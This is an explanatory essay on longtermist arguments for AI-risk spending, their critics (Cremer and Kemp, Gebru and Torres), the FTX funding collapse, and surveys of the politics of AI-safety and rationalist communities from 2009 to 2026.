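They test the thesis by asking what $100 can buy. For the near future, they use bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For the far future, they estimate the expected number of future people, which is an average weighted by probability. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ and their low one is 10¹⁸. For a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, they assume that humanity stays on Earth, never creates conscious machines and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species.

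Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI starts from a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century. They suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, which would lower the probability of one by 1 in 100,000. Each $100 of that spending would lower it by 1 in a trillion. Multiplying that reduction by the number of future people gives the bottom row of this table, which shows the average number of lives saved per $100.

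| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI safety spending beats bednets on the restricted estimate, and it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard data support their figures for it. The $1 billion could be 4,000 times less effective than they suppose and still match bednets, but this margin only helps if they have overestimated a benefit. If the money made catastrophe more likely, for example by helping companies build powerful systems sooner, the same multiplication would make the harm enormous.

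They spend more time on the objection that the effects of any action fade like ripples in a pond. They answer that some conditions last once the world has entered them. Extinction is one, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Others are permanent rule by a superintelligence and a dictatorship that uses a superintelligence to crush every rebellion and then hands power to it. If people can change the odds of entering such a state, the effect of doing so does not fade.

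Greaves and MacAskill assume total utilitarianism to make the arithmetic possible, then argue that their conclusion holds without most of that theory. They are less sure of their assumption that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth the benefit multiplied by its probability. Anyone who rejects this assumption can deny that a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way outweighs every other consideration.

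In his popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill retreated to the claim that protecting future generations is *a* key moral priority of our time, rather than *the* key priority, as strong longtermism holds. He explained that he was more confident of the weaker claim, and that for now the two usually have the same practical implications. A reader can accept the weaker claim and still put poverty first.

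### The case from people already alive

In April 2022, a few months before the book came out, the blogger Scott Alexander complained in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that effective altruists were making AI risk needlessly hard to believe in. Alexander (2022) cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave AI a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that timeline, he wrote, uncontrolled AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He saw no point in first persuading people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

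Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, had made a similar case two months earlier in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. He thought the case required only a belief that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within one's lifetime. He compared that 1% with bridges and planes, for which everybody demands a failure rate far below 0.1%. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, cared more about living people than about distant generations and did not really consider himself a longtermist, yet he worked full time on preventing an AI catastrophe.

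The argument relies less on ethics and more on prediction. Nanda conceded that these beliefs are strange, and that longtermist ethics may matter much more to people who think the estimated probabilities are too high. If the chance of extinction from AI were one in a million, the expected loss among eight billion living people would be 8,000 lives, which is serious but not obviously a reason to change careers.

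MacAskill replied to Alexander that people should promote what they fundamentally care about rather than a means to it, because the means may stop serving that end. He worried that listeners who cared only about the present generation might learn that AI could transform the world, decide that a "digital immortality of bliss" was worth a small risk of extinction, and start supporting faster AI. Bostrom had made the same point in 2003 about people who count only the living. MacAskill also cited survey tests by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which messages about the long-term future did about as well with educated members of the public as messages about existential risk. Respondents in the same tests were also asked which dangers governments should prepare for, and AI came last of about ten.

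Alexander and Nanda were discussing how to persuade individuals. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley later made a fuller argument for governments that also leaves future generations aside. Officials already decide what to spend on road safety by estimating how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people.

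They take their probabilities from Ord, who estimated a 10% chance over the next century of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, a 3% chance of one caused by engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk per century and about 1.85% per decade. Since such a disaster would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

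Shulman and Thornley then price a ten-year programme of pandemic detection, nuclear diplomacy, AI safety research and similar measures at under $400 billion, and assume that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit comes out as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest official American figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
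3. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit arrives late, reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The programme is therefore worth its cost even if benefits to foreigners and unborn Americans are ignored. With a cut of 0.5 points and less pessimistic values for the other figures, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

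The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement that the measures have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe over the decade. On the cautious figures, the programme would fail the test if the true reduction in risk were below about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a very small share of the cost, and most of the rest goes on pandemics, so the total by itself does not show that the AI part is worthwhile. But on the same cautious figures, the $10 billion would be justified if it lowered the risk over the decade by only about one chance in 65,000.

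### What longtermism still adds

Concern about AI can therefore be justified without longtermism, as long as the risk to living people is not tiny. But longtermism still affects how much to give up for safety. Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed strong longtermism would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts to pay for very small reductions in risk. It might pay scientists high salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents would spend their lives ready to restart civilisation. Voters would throw such a government out, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to ask governments only for what passes a cost-benefit test. They expect this to achieve almost as much, because the best measures pass the test and later ones add less and less. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes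 half a percentage point and the second removes a quarter.

Shulman and Thornley make an exception for refuges, which would shelter too few people to be worth the money for the present generation but might let humanity recover. They think governments should fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. If every American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists may try to persuade citizens to be more generous, but Shulman and Thornley reject the idea that longtermists should lobby in private for more than the test allows. A longtermist who accepts this keeps an unusual moral view while supporting policies that others can accept without sharing it. If an organisation's staff took this approach, their beliefs would be a poor guide to its proposals.

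Longtermism also changes how much worse extinction seems than lesser disasters. Suppose one catastrophe kills 99% of eight billion people and the survivors eventually rebuild, while another kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only the living count, but more than 12,000 times worse if one adds even Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people. This affects how one divides a budget. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about one in 20, but the chance of a nuclear existential catastrophe at only one in 1,000, so a strong longtermist would move money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and engineered diseases.

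Alexander gave the example that if being poor is 10% as bad as dying, rescuing a billion people from poverty does as much good for people alive today as removing a 1% chance of a war that would kill ten billion. A longtermist would strongly prefer to remove the risk of war. Alexander doubted that anyone faces such choices in practice, and thought most of the longtermists he knew were trying to influence the next hundred years anyway.

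The two views also differ on how long it is worth waiting, which matters more for AI than for nuclear war. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of those alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end ageing and disease. Someone who counts only the living would then accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, while Bostrom's utilitarian would wait millions of years for the same reduction. They could therefore disagree about whether to pause AI for a decade even if they agreed about every probability.

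### The charge of techno-utopianism

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers who studied existential risk, criticised the foundations of their own field. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They say its supporters define a catastrophe as the loss of a future full of advanced technology and happy posthumans, and feel obliged to secure that future even by exceptional means.

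Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unusual group holds these beliefs and wants to make policy for everybody, though they do not try to prove the beliefs false. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. Most of the field's researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding came from technology billionaires. Cremer and Kemp republished the paper as a book chapter in 2024. In its summary, they also accuse the approach of serving the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

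Cremer and Kemp think Ord's attempt at neutrality failed. In *The Precipice*, he leaves humanity's potential undefined but ends with an admiring picture of expansion into space, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. He also asks humanity to become safe before deciding what its potential is, although nobody can identify threats to that potential without some idea of what it is. Ord could reply that extinction is bad on almost any view. Cremer and Kemp agree, and for that reason want scientists to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of the far future.

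Cremer and Kemp pointed out that Ord called AI the greatest danger but recommended research into making it safe rather than stopping or delaying it, while researchers on existential risk were often willing to ban dangerous experiments in biology. They suspected that the difference came from wanting a techno-utopian future, which requires AI but not more infectious viruses. That suspicion was reasonable in 2021, but it has fit the field less well since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Yudkowsky's institute now campaigns against building superintelligence at all.

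In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) described how hard it had been to publish the paper, which had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She said some senior scholars had tried to stop it, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She called on effective altruists to break up their large funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, protect whistleblowers and make funding decisions more transparent.

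Funders answered in the comments that they would not hold the paper against anyone. One wrote that whoever had predicted such a reaction "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and MacAskill apologised for the authors' experience and offered to help pay for more criticism. These assurances carry some weight, and nobody in the discussion identified a grant that had been withdrawn, but the scholars may still have had reason to be afraid. Another commenter stayed anonymous because open disagreement would "probably destroy any prospects" of a job or grant from effective altruist organisations.

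The sharpest criticism of the paper came from a commenter called Rubi, who found it poorly argued. Rubi said Cremer and Kemp covered too much and ignored obvious replies, especially the case for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Cremer answered that the paper was closer to a research agenda, a list of open questions, and that the strategy Rubi raised lacked support in peer-reviewed work. Rubi had a point, because Bostrom had argued in 2002 that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, and Cremer and Kemp should have answered him when they presented bans as the simpler choice.

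The complaint about democracy does not depend on that dispute, and Shulman and Thornley later accepted much of the complaint. They agree that most people do not share strong longtermism and that a democratic government cannot act on it. They propose basing policy on what citizens are willing to pay for, while Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate about which risks to take. Nanda's position poses a different problem for Cremer and Kemp's paper, because he rejected the moral views they attribute to the dominant approach and still chose the same work.

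### The money, and the collapse of FTX

Cremer and Kemp listed where the field's money came from. The largest source was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 1 December 2021 it had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, and $99 million for work on biosecurity and pandemics. It had given the Future of Humanity Institute more than $14 million, and had set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, with $55 million. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin helped fund the institute's $25 million programme on AI safety.

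Critics on the left had already noticed this. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) pointed to the large sums that Bostrom's institute had received from Musk and from Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire who co-founded the Cambridge centre. The sums were small by the standards of governments or AI companies. Greaves and MacAskill put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk at under $30 million a year in 2020. But the field was also small, so a few donors could decide much of what it studied.

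Far more money came in February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. Beckstead, who ran the fund, and MacAskill, who advised it, were two of the philosophers who had built the case for longtermism. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other projects. FTX money also funded an investment of about $500 million in Anthropic. In his post that April, Alexander named the fund as one sign that "long-termism" was taking over the branding of effective altruism.

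FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. The fund's team had resigned the day before. Organisations that were counting on the fund's grants lost them, and some that had already received money had to consider whether FTX's creditors could reclaim it. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

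The collapse came three months after *What We Owe the Future* was published. MacAskill had described the book's early reception as mostly positive, with objections to utilitarianism, Musk's endorsement and the movement's closeness to billionaires. After November, critics could point to a billionaire who had funded longtermist projects with stolen money. The fraud did not refute any premise of the argument, since it has no bearing on how bad extinction would be. But it made more vivid the old worry that people who believe the future contains 10²⁴ lives can excuse almost anything they do in the present.

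The evidence of damage is stronger for effective altruism's reputation than for longtermism's. In 2025, people with close ties to the movement were still calling themselves only "EA adjacent", and Nanda thought it worth announcing that he was still an effective altruist. In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, Nanda (2025) wrote that FTX was a good reminder not to do "evil things for galaxy brained altruistic reasons", but had no bearing on whether people should look for effective ways to do good. The loss of the Future Fund also left AI safety more dependent on Open Philanthropy, less than a year after Cremer had asked effective altruists to spread their funding more widely.

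## What members say about their politics, 2009 to 2026

Most people who answer surveys in and around AI safety describe themselves as left of centre. A minority call themselves libertarian, and hardly any call themselves conservative. Conservatives were also scarce in the first survey of LessWrong readers, in 2009, but libertarians were the largest group. Only one of the surveys described here specifically sampled AI safety researchers. The others covered effective altruists or readers of rationalist websites, many of whom don't work in AI safety.

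### Alignment researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI safety, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. It also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did no such work. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that roughly 55% of the researchers identified as progressive to some extent, compared with roughly 80% of the effective altruists. Four researchers and two effective altruists identified as conservative.

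Chance can't easily explain a gap of 25 points. If AE Studio had drawn names at random, the margin of error would have been about 9 points for the researchers and 5 for the effective altruists. But the respondents were volunteers, and a margin of error doesn't account for people who never saw the posts or ignored them. Respondents who named an employer included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and people from training programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp, but nobody from Google DeepMind. The sample also left out policy staff and campaigners, whose politics may well differ from those of people who train models.

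AE Studio gave the researchers and the effective altruists a standard questionnaire about moral values. Neither group valued tradition much. The effective altruists put more weight on compassion than the researchers did. The researchers leaned somewhat towards liberty, while the effective altruists leaned away from it. Even so, about two-thirds of the researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development.

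Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about a quarter thought its shift towards them had been good. The respondents had expected more than 40% of effective altruists to agree with each statement. They also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that other effective altruists would put AI risk and existential risk at the top. AE Studio noted that these predictions matched how funding was distributed more closely than the respondents' own opinions did, and suggested that people had mistaken the priorities of funders like Open Philanthropy for the community's.

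The result partly reflects the sample, because AE Studio had sent everyone working on technical alignment to the other survey, and they are the effective altruists most likely to consider AI risk a promising cause. Still, the finding supports what Nanda and Alexander had said in 2022, that people around AI safety often aren't committed longtermists. LessWrong readers gave a similar answer in 2023, when 461 of them rated how well "longtermist" described them on a scale from 1 to 7 and the average was 4, the midpoint.

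### Effective altruists

The EA Survey is much larger and has asked about politics in most editions since 2014. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents, of whom 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right. Another 7.3% chose "libertarian", which was a separate option. The organisers warn that nobody can check whether the sample is representative, because the true make-up of the movement is unknown. They suspect that less engaged members are less likely to take part.

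The centre-left has grown steadily since 2014. Libertarians are rarer than in the early years, though their share has barely changed lately. The share on the left, not counting the centre-left, fell by more than a quarter between 2022 and 2024, the sharpest recent change. One reader of the results pointed out that about 40% fewer people had taken the survey than in 2022, and guessed that many leftists had quit the movement over its scandals.

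The organisers could test this guess, because most respondents log in or give an email address, which makes it possible to follow the same person from one survey to the next. About 77% of those who had called themselves left in 2022 did not reappear in 2024. The figures for the centre-left and centre were 73% and 74%, so the left had not vanished at a much higher rate. The right and centre-right disappeared more often, at 83% and 85%, but they had only 79 people between them to begin with. People who did reappear had often changed their answer:

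| Answer in 2022 | People followed | Left in 2024 | Centre-left | Centre | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 228 | 154 | 61 | 4 | 9 |
| Centre-left | 292 | 7 | 246 | 32 | 7 |
| Centre | 54 | 1 | 1 | 46 | 6 |

In the column totals for these 574 people, the left fell from 228 to 162, the centre-left gained a few, and the centre rose from 54 to 82. The labels people chose moved towards the centre, but their opinions may not have. Someone whose views hadn't changed could have stopped saying "left" because the word had come to suggest a kind of activism they disliked. The comparison also can't distinguish people who abandoned effective altruism from people who skipped a questionnaire.

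### Readers of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

Scott Alexander ran the first LessWrong survey and published the results in 2009 as *Survey Results*. Almost all of the 166 respondents were men, and only 138 gave usable answers about politics, since some refused every label and sent him manifestos. Other volunteers have since taken over the survey, which they advertise mainly on LessWrong. Respondents pick the label that fits them best from a list. The table shows percentages of those who answered the politics question, recalculated where the published figures used a different base.

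| Year | Answers | Libertarian | Liberal | Social democrat or socialist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 138 | 45% | 38% | 12% | 4% |
| 2014 | 1,456 | 26% | 29% | 40% | 5% |
| 2022 | 165 | 34% | 27% | 23% | 2% |
| 2023 | 493 | 25% | 32% | 29% | 2% |
| 2024 | 258 | 28% | 36% | 21% | 5% |

In 2023, 32.3% of respondents called themselves liberal, 25.2% libertarian, 22.3% social democrat, 6.3% socialist and 2.0% conservative. Most of the rest chose less common labels such as "anarchist" or "green".

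Some of the differences between rows come from changes to the answer options. In 2014 the organisers renamed the "socialist" option "social democratic" without changing its description, and about eight percentage points of respondents moved to it from "liberal". In 2022 the organiser added a write-in option, which drew some respondents away from the listed answers, and libertarians were the largest group. He removed the option in 2023, and liberals became the largest group. *2022 Survey Results* also contains two incompatible tables of American party membership. One lists two Republicans and the other seven, while both list 36 Democrats. In samples this small, stray clicks can look like a trend.

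Some of the community's few conservatives are not conservative in the usual sense. In a 2014 essay, Alexander wrote that among American readers who identified with a major party, about 80% were Democrats and 20% were Republicans, but that most of those Republicans were libertarians who considered the party the lesser evil. When "libertarian" was an option, only about 4% chose "conservative". Three of those four percentage points were neoreactionaries, members of a small internet movement that wanted something like a king, which left about 1% who were ordinary American conservatives.

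Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a much bigger survey, because every subscriber gets the invitation by email. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 respondents. The share with a favourable view of Donald Trump had risen from 4.3% to 7.4% in a year, a figure Alexander ironically called "whopping". The answers about crime surprised him more. His comment section is full of demands for harsher punishment, yet 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

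That contrast is relevant to a dispute among rationalists about whether their community has moved to the right. Those who think it has point to more links to right-wing writers, more talk of raising birth rates and less faith in government. Sceptics answer that LessWrong was discussing neoreactionaries and libertarian economists a decade ago, and that the political labels members choose in surveys have hardly changed. The surveys support the sceptics' view that any shift has been small. But people who complain of a shift are mostly describing what members post, and a few prolific writers can change a website's tone even if its readers' politics stay the same.

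Comparisons with the general public need particular care. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares Alexander's readers with a large national sample of Americans, using code mostly written by an AI, and tells readers to be suspicious of the results. The national survey's question was about AI taking jobs, while Alexander's was about existential risk, so the two aren't comparable in the chart that seems to show his readers worrying less about AI than other Americans do.

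### How far these readers stand in for AI safety

The surveys all find few conservatives, but their samples overlap because many people take more than one. In 2022, 48% of LessWrong respondents had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. In 2023, 28% considered themselves effective altruists and another 35% answered "sorta". AE Studio found the alignment researchers it surveyed on the same forums, which may be why their politics look more like those of LessWrong readers than those of effective altruists. In 2024, 57% of LessWrong respondents chose "liberal", "social democrat" or "socialist".

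Most LessWrong survey respondents don't work on AI. In 2024, 41 of the 267 people who named a profession, or about 15%, worked or studied in AI, and some of them may have been building AI products with no interest in safety. This group is small enough that its politics could easily be unusual without much effect on the overall results. But the whole survey contained only 13 conservatives, so even if all of them had worked in AI, they would have made up less than a third of the group.

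*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) also invites answers from people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent", partly because they make a useful comparison group. Including them suits a study of the website's audience, but it makes the survey a poorer guide to the staff of AI safety organisations, for whom AE Studio's small sample remains the closest match.

### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

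The community's best-known rule about politics comes from Yudkowsky's short 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer". He argued that people treat arguments as soldiers because they evolved in small groups where being on the losing side could be fatal. In his account, they defend every argument for their own side and attack every argument for the other, because anything else feels like treachery.

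His advice was narrower than the title suggests. He told writers who want to teach clear thinking to avoid examples from current politics, and suggested using Louis XVI as an example if the point is about politics itself. He objected to a textbook puzzle in AI that asks whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. He thought the puzzle distracted students from the logic and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He did not ask readers to give up their political opinions, or even to keep the site apolitical.

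*2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four* reports turnout of 68.9% among respondents in their countries' most recent national elections, compared with 54.9% for the American electorate. Of the 923 Americans who answered a question about party registration, 451 had not registered with any party, 358 were Democrats and 72 were Republicans. Democrats made up five out of six of those registered with one of the two main parties.

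The norm affects how people argue and how organisations present themselves more than where members stand. Yudkowsky's advice was about examples in blog posts. The recent LessWrong essay extends it to public life in general, telling safety advocates to keep quiet about other causes. But if an organisation's staff lean left, their silence may not impress a Republican official who looks up their voter registrations.

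### The grey tribe

Alexander offered a cultural explanation in the same 2014 essay, "I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup". He described two American tribes, whose members differ in religion, food and entertainment as well as politics. The Red Tribe is conservative, often evangelical, and likes guns and American football. The Blue Tribe is liberal, educated and vaguely agnostic. He added a smaller Grey Tribe of libertarian-leaning atheists who read a lot of blogs, use Uber, and are annoyed that anyone still has to argue about gay rights.

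Many rationalists recognised themselves in the essay, and people kept using its idea long afterwards. The idea fits the libertarians well. They made up between a quarter and a third of LessWrong respondents in the surveys since 2022, a far larger share than among effective altruists. It also explains why people with such views might be uncomfortable with progressive activists without being drawn to the Republican Party.

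The Grey Tribe label is weaker as a claim about political independence. Alexander himself wrote that for most purposes one could count the Grey Tribe as part of the Blue. Party registrations support this, as does his readers' low opinion of Trump. The label also fits effective altruists badly. Seven in ten of them place themselves on the left or centre-left, and AE Studio found that they lean away from liberty as a moral value.

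### Liberal aims and little faith in government

Another account holds that members who call themselves "left" are really technocratic liberals, who want liberal ends but trust experts and evidence, rather than mass movements, to reach them. Testing this requires asking about policies rather than labels. *2022 Survey Results* gives LessWrong respondents' average support for several policies on a scale from 1 to 5. Support averaged 4.2 for abortion rights, 4.1 for open immigration and 3.7 for a basic income, but was slightly below the midpoint for raising taxes (2.7) and the minimum wage (2.8).

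At least half of the 163 respondents chose 2 or 3 on taxes, so the average was not just socialists and libertarians cancelling each other out. Opinions were more spread out in 2014, when the much larger sample averaged 3.1 on taxes and 3.2 on the minimum wage. In both years respondents were clearly liberal on social questions and close to the centre on economic ones. They supported giving people money but had doubts about setting wages by law, a combination more common among economists than in either American party.

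In 2023, 394 LessWrong respondents gave an average rating of 2.0 out of 5 to the statement that the government knows well how to balance costs and benefits. This qualifies the "technocratic" half of the description. The respondents may judge governments harshly because they care a great deal about costs and benefits, but people with this attitude would not happily hand decisions to existing agencies. Members who share this low opinion of government but support giving it more power over AI have to believe either that AI is a special case or that a flawed regulator is better than none.

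No sample of AI safety researchers was asked these policy questions. AE Studio found that researchers lean towards liberty, which suggests they might answer like LessWrong readers, though the effective altruists among them might be more conventionally left-wing.

### Donations

Political donations are a useful check on what people say about their politics. American campaigns must report the employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, so anyone can look up gifts from the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI. But counting donors and adding up dollars can lead to opposite conclusions about a group's politics.

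In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. To match that sum, about 3,600 colleagues would each have to give a Democratic candidate $7,000, the legal maximum for a primary and general election combined. Most of the money donated by a company's staff could therefore go to Republicans even if the staff were overwhelmingly Democratic. Working at an AI company also doesn't make a donor part of the AI safety community, since these companies employ salespeople, lawyers and engineers who have never worked on safety.

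The same problem affects a claim by the right-wing news site Breitbart that 99.8% of $200 million in donations went to Democrats. If the roughly one thousand people who work full time in AI safety organisations had given all of it, they would have averaged $200,000 each. A total of that size must come mostly from a few very rich donors, whose choices are weak evidence of the politics of a researcher on an ordinary salary.

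The percentage also depends on which rich donors one includes. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy, pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. Sam Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million around the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats according to public records, but he later said he had secretly given about as much to Republicans. His colleague Ryan Salame openly gave Republicans about $24 million. Salame's donations alone equal 12% of $200 million, so a total that is 99.8% Democratic must exclude him. Leaving him out is defensible, because he was never a prominent effective altruist, but anyone who counts Bankman-Fried's money as the movement's needs a reason to ignore the money that went to Republicans.

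## The criticism from AI ethics and the left, 2020 to 2026

Most people around AI safety place themselves left of centre, but some of their harshest critics are also on the left. In the best-known criticism, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that AI safety and the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that could do any intellectual task) belong to one movement. They trace this movement to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

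### Stochastic parrots and the pause letter

In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. She and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which warned that large language models used a lot of energy and learned prejudices from text nobody had checked. Google objected to the paper, and in December Gebru lost her job. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

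Her dislike of effective altruism is older than that. In a 2023 conversation with Torres, whose transcript Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalls hearing more than ten years earlier about an effective altruist conference where Peter Thiel gave the keynote. An attendee told her that even a minute chance of a superintelligence wiping out humanity outweighed other problems, because so many people could live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but its believers were then on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them. By 2023 they had founded or financed some of its largest companies, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

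The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support of a pause, brought the quarrel to a wide audience. Gebru and three of her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but thought fearmongering about imaginary "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals. They wanted rules that would make companies document their training data and answer for what their systems produce. In the Truthdig conversation Gebru also mentioned the badly paid workers who filter chatbots' output, refugees who face AI systems at borders, and people the police wrongly accuse after a face-recognition error.

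Bristow and colleagues report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that some critics also argued that rich people prefer to worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else suffers first.

The critics could quote prominent people on the other side. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites two remarks from 2023. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, other issues cease to matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was asked about Gebru's paper and said that machines smarter than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Both men compared how bad the harms would be but not how likely they are. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million can agree with them and still work on discrimination first. Gebru and her co-authors also left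 a gap in their argument when they called the danger imaginary, because the presence of one harm is no evidence that another will never happen.

### The argument of "The TESCREAL bundle"

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, about a year after they began using the acronym in public. The paper was part of a special issue on AI and power. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the issue's editors thought the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what computer scientists could publish in mainstream venues.

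The letters in TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the singularity that Vernor Vinge described. Modern cosmists want to settle space and eventually re-engineer it. Their leading figure, Ben Goertzel, helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence".

Torres says the acronym began as a way to save words. The two kept having to explain that Nick Bostrom was a transhumanist who had taken part in the extropian movement, expected a singularity, worked closely with Goertzel, shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism and helped to found longtermism. They then had to give a similar explanation for each of the other people they discussed.

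Gebru and Torres drew on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Their argument has five steps.

1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, the other six ideologies are closely tied to it, and eugenicists' prejudices survive among their followers.
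2. The seven share members and donors.
3. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and they also drive the movement that warns against it.
4. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Such systems already harm people, and talk of extinction helps their makers to avoid responsibility.
5. Researchers should therefore give up AGI and build systems for defined tasks.

Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and they accept that many people in the field may not notice how close they are to these views.

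### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to change populations over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began with genetic engineering, which made it conceivable to alter human traits within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two. Globaia's digest of their paper dates the word to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley used it as the title of an essay. Two years later, Huxley became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

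This history is sound for transhumanism. Socialists such as Sidney Webb also supported eugenics, however, so this ancestry isn't specifically right-wing. Effective altruism has a looser connection to eugenics and owes more to Peter Singer's arguments about global poverty. Gebru herself said in the Truthdig conversation that rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism don't have to be transhumanist. She thought all seven ideologies shared the wish to maximise some kind of utility, but utilitarianism is about a century older than Galton's eugenics.

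Whether present-day transhumanism is eugenics depends on the definition. Philosophers use "liberal eugenics" for a policy that lets parents choose their children's genes without state compulsion. Such a policy is eugenics if the term covers any attempt to improve inherited traits, which would also include screening embryos for a fatal disease, but not if the term requires coercion. Torres thinks a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. This is a serious worry, because parents may have little real choice once schools and employers expect enhanced children, but it is a prediction about a policy and needs its own evidence.

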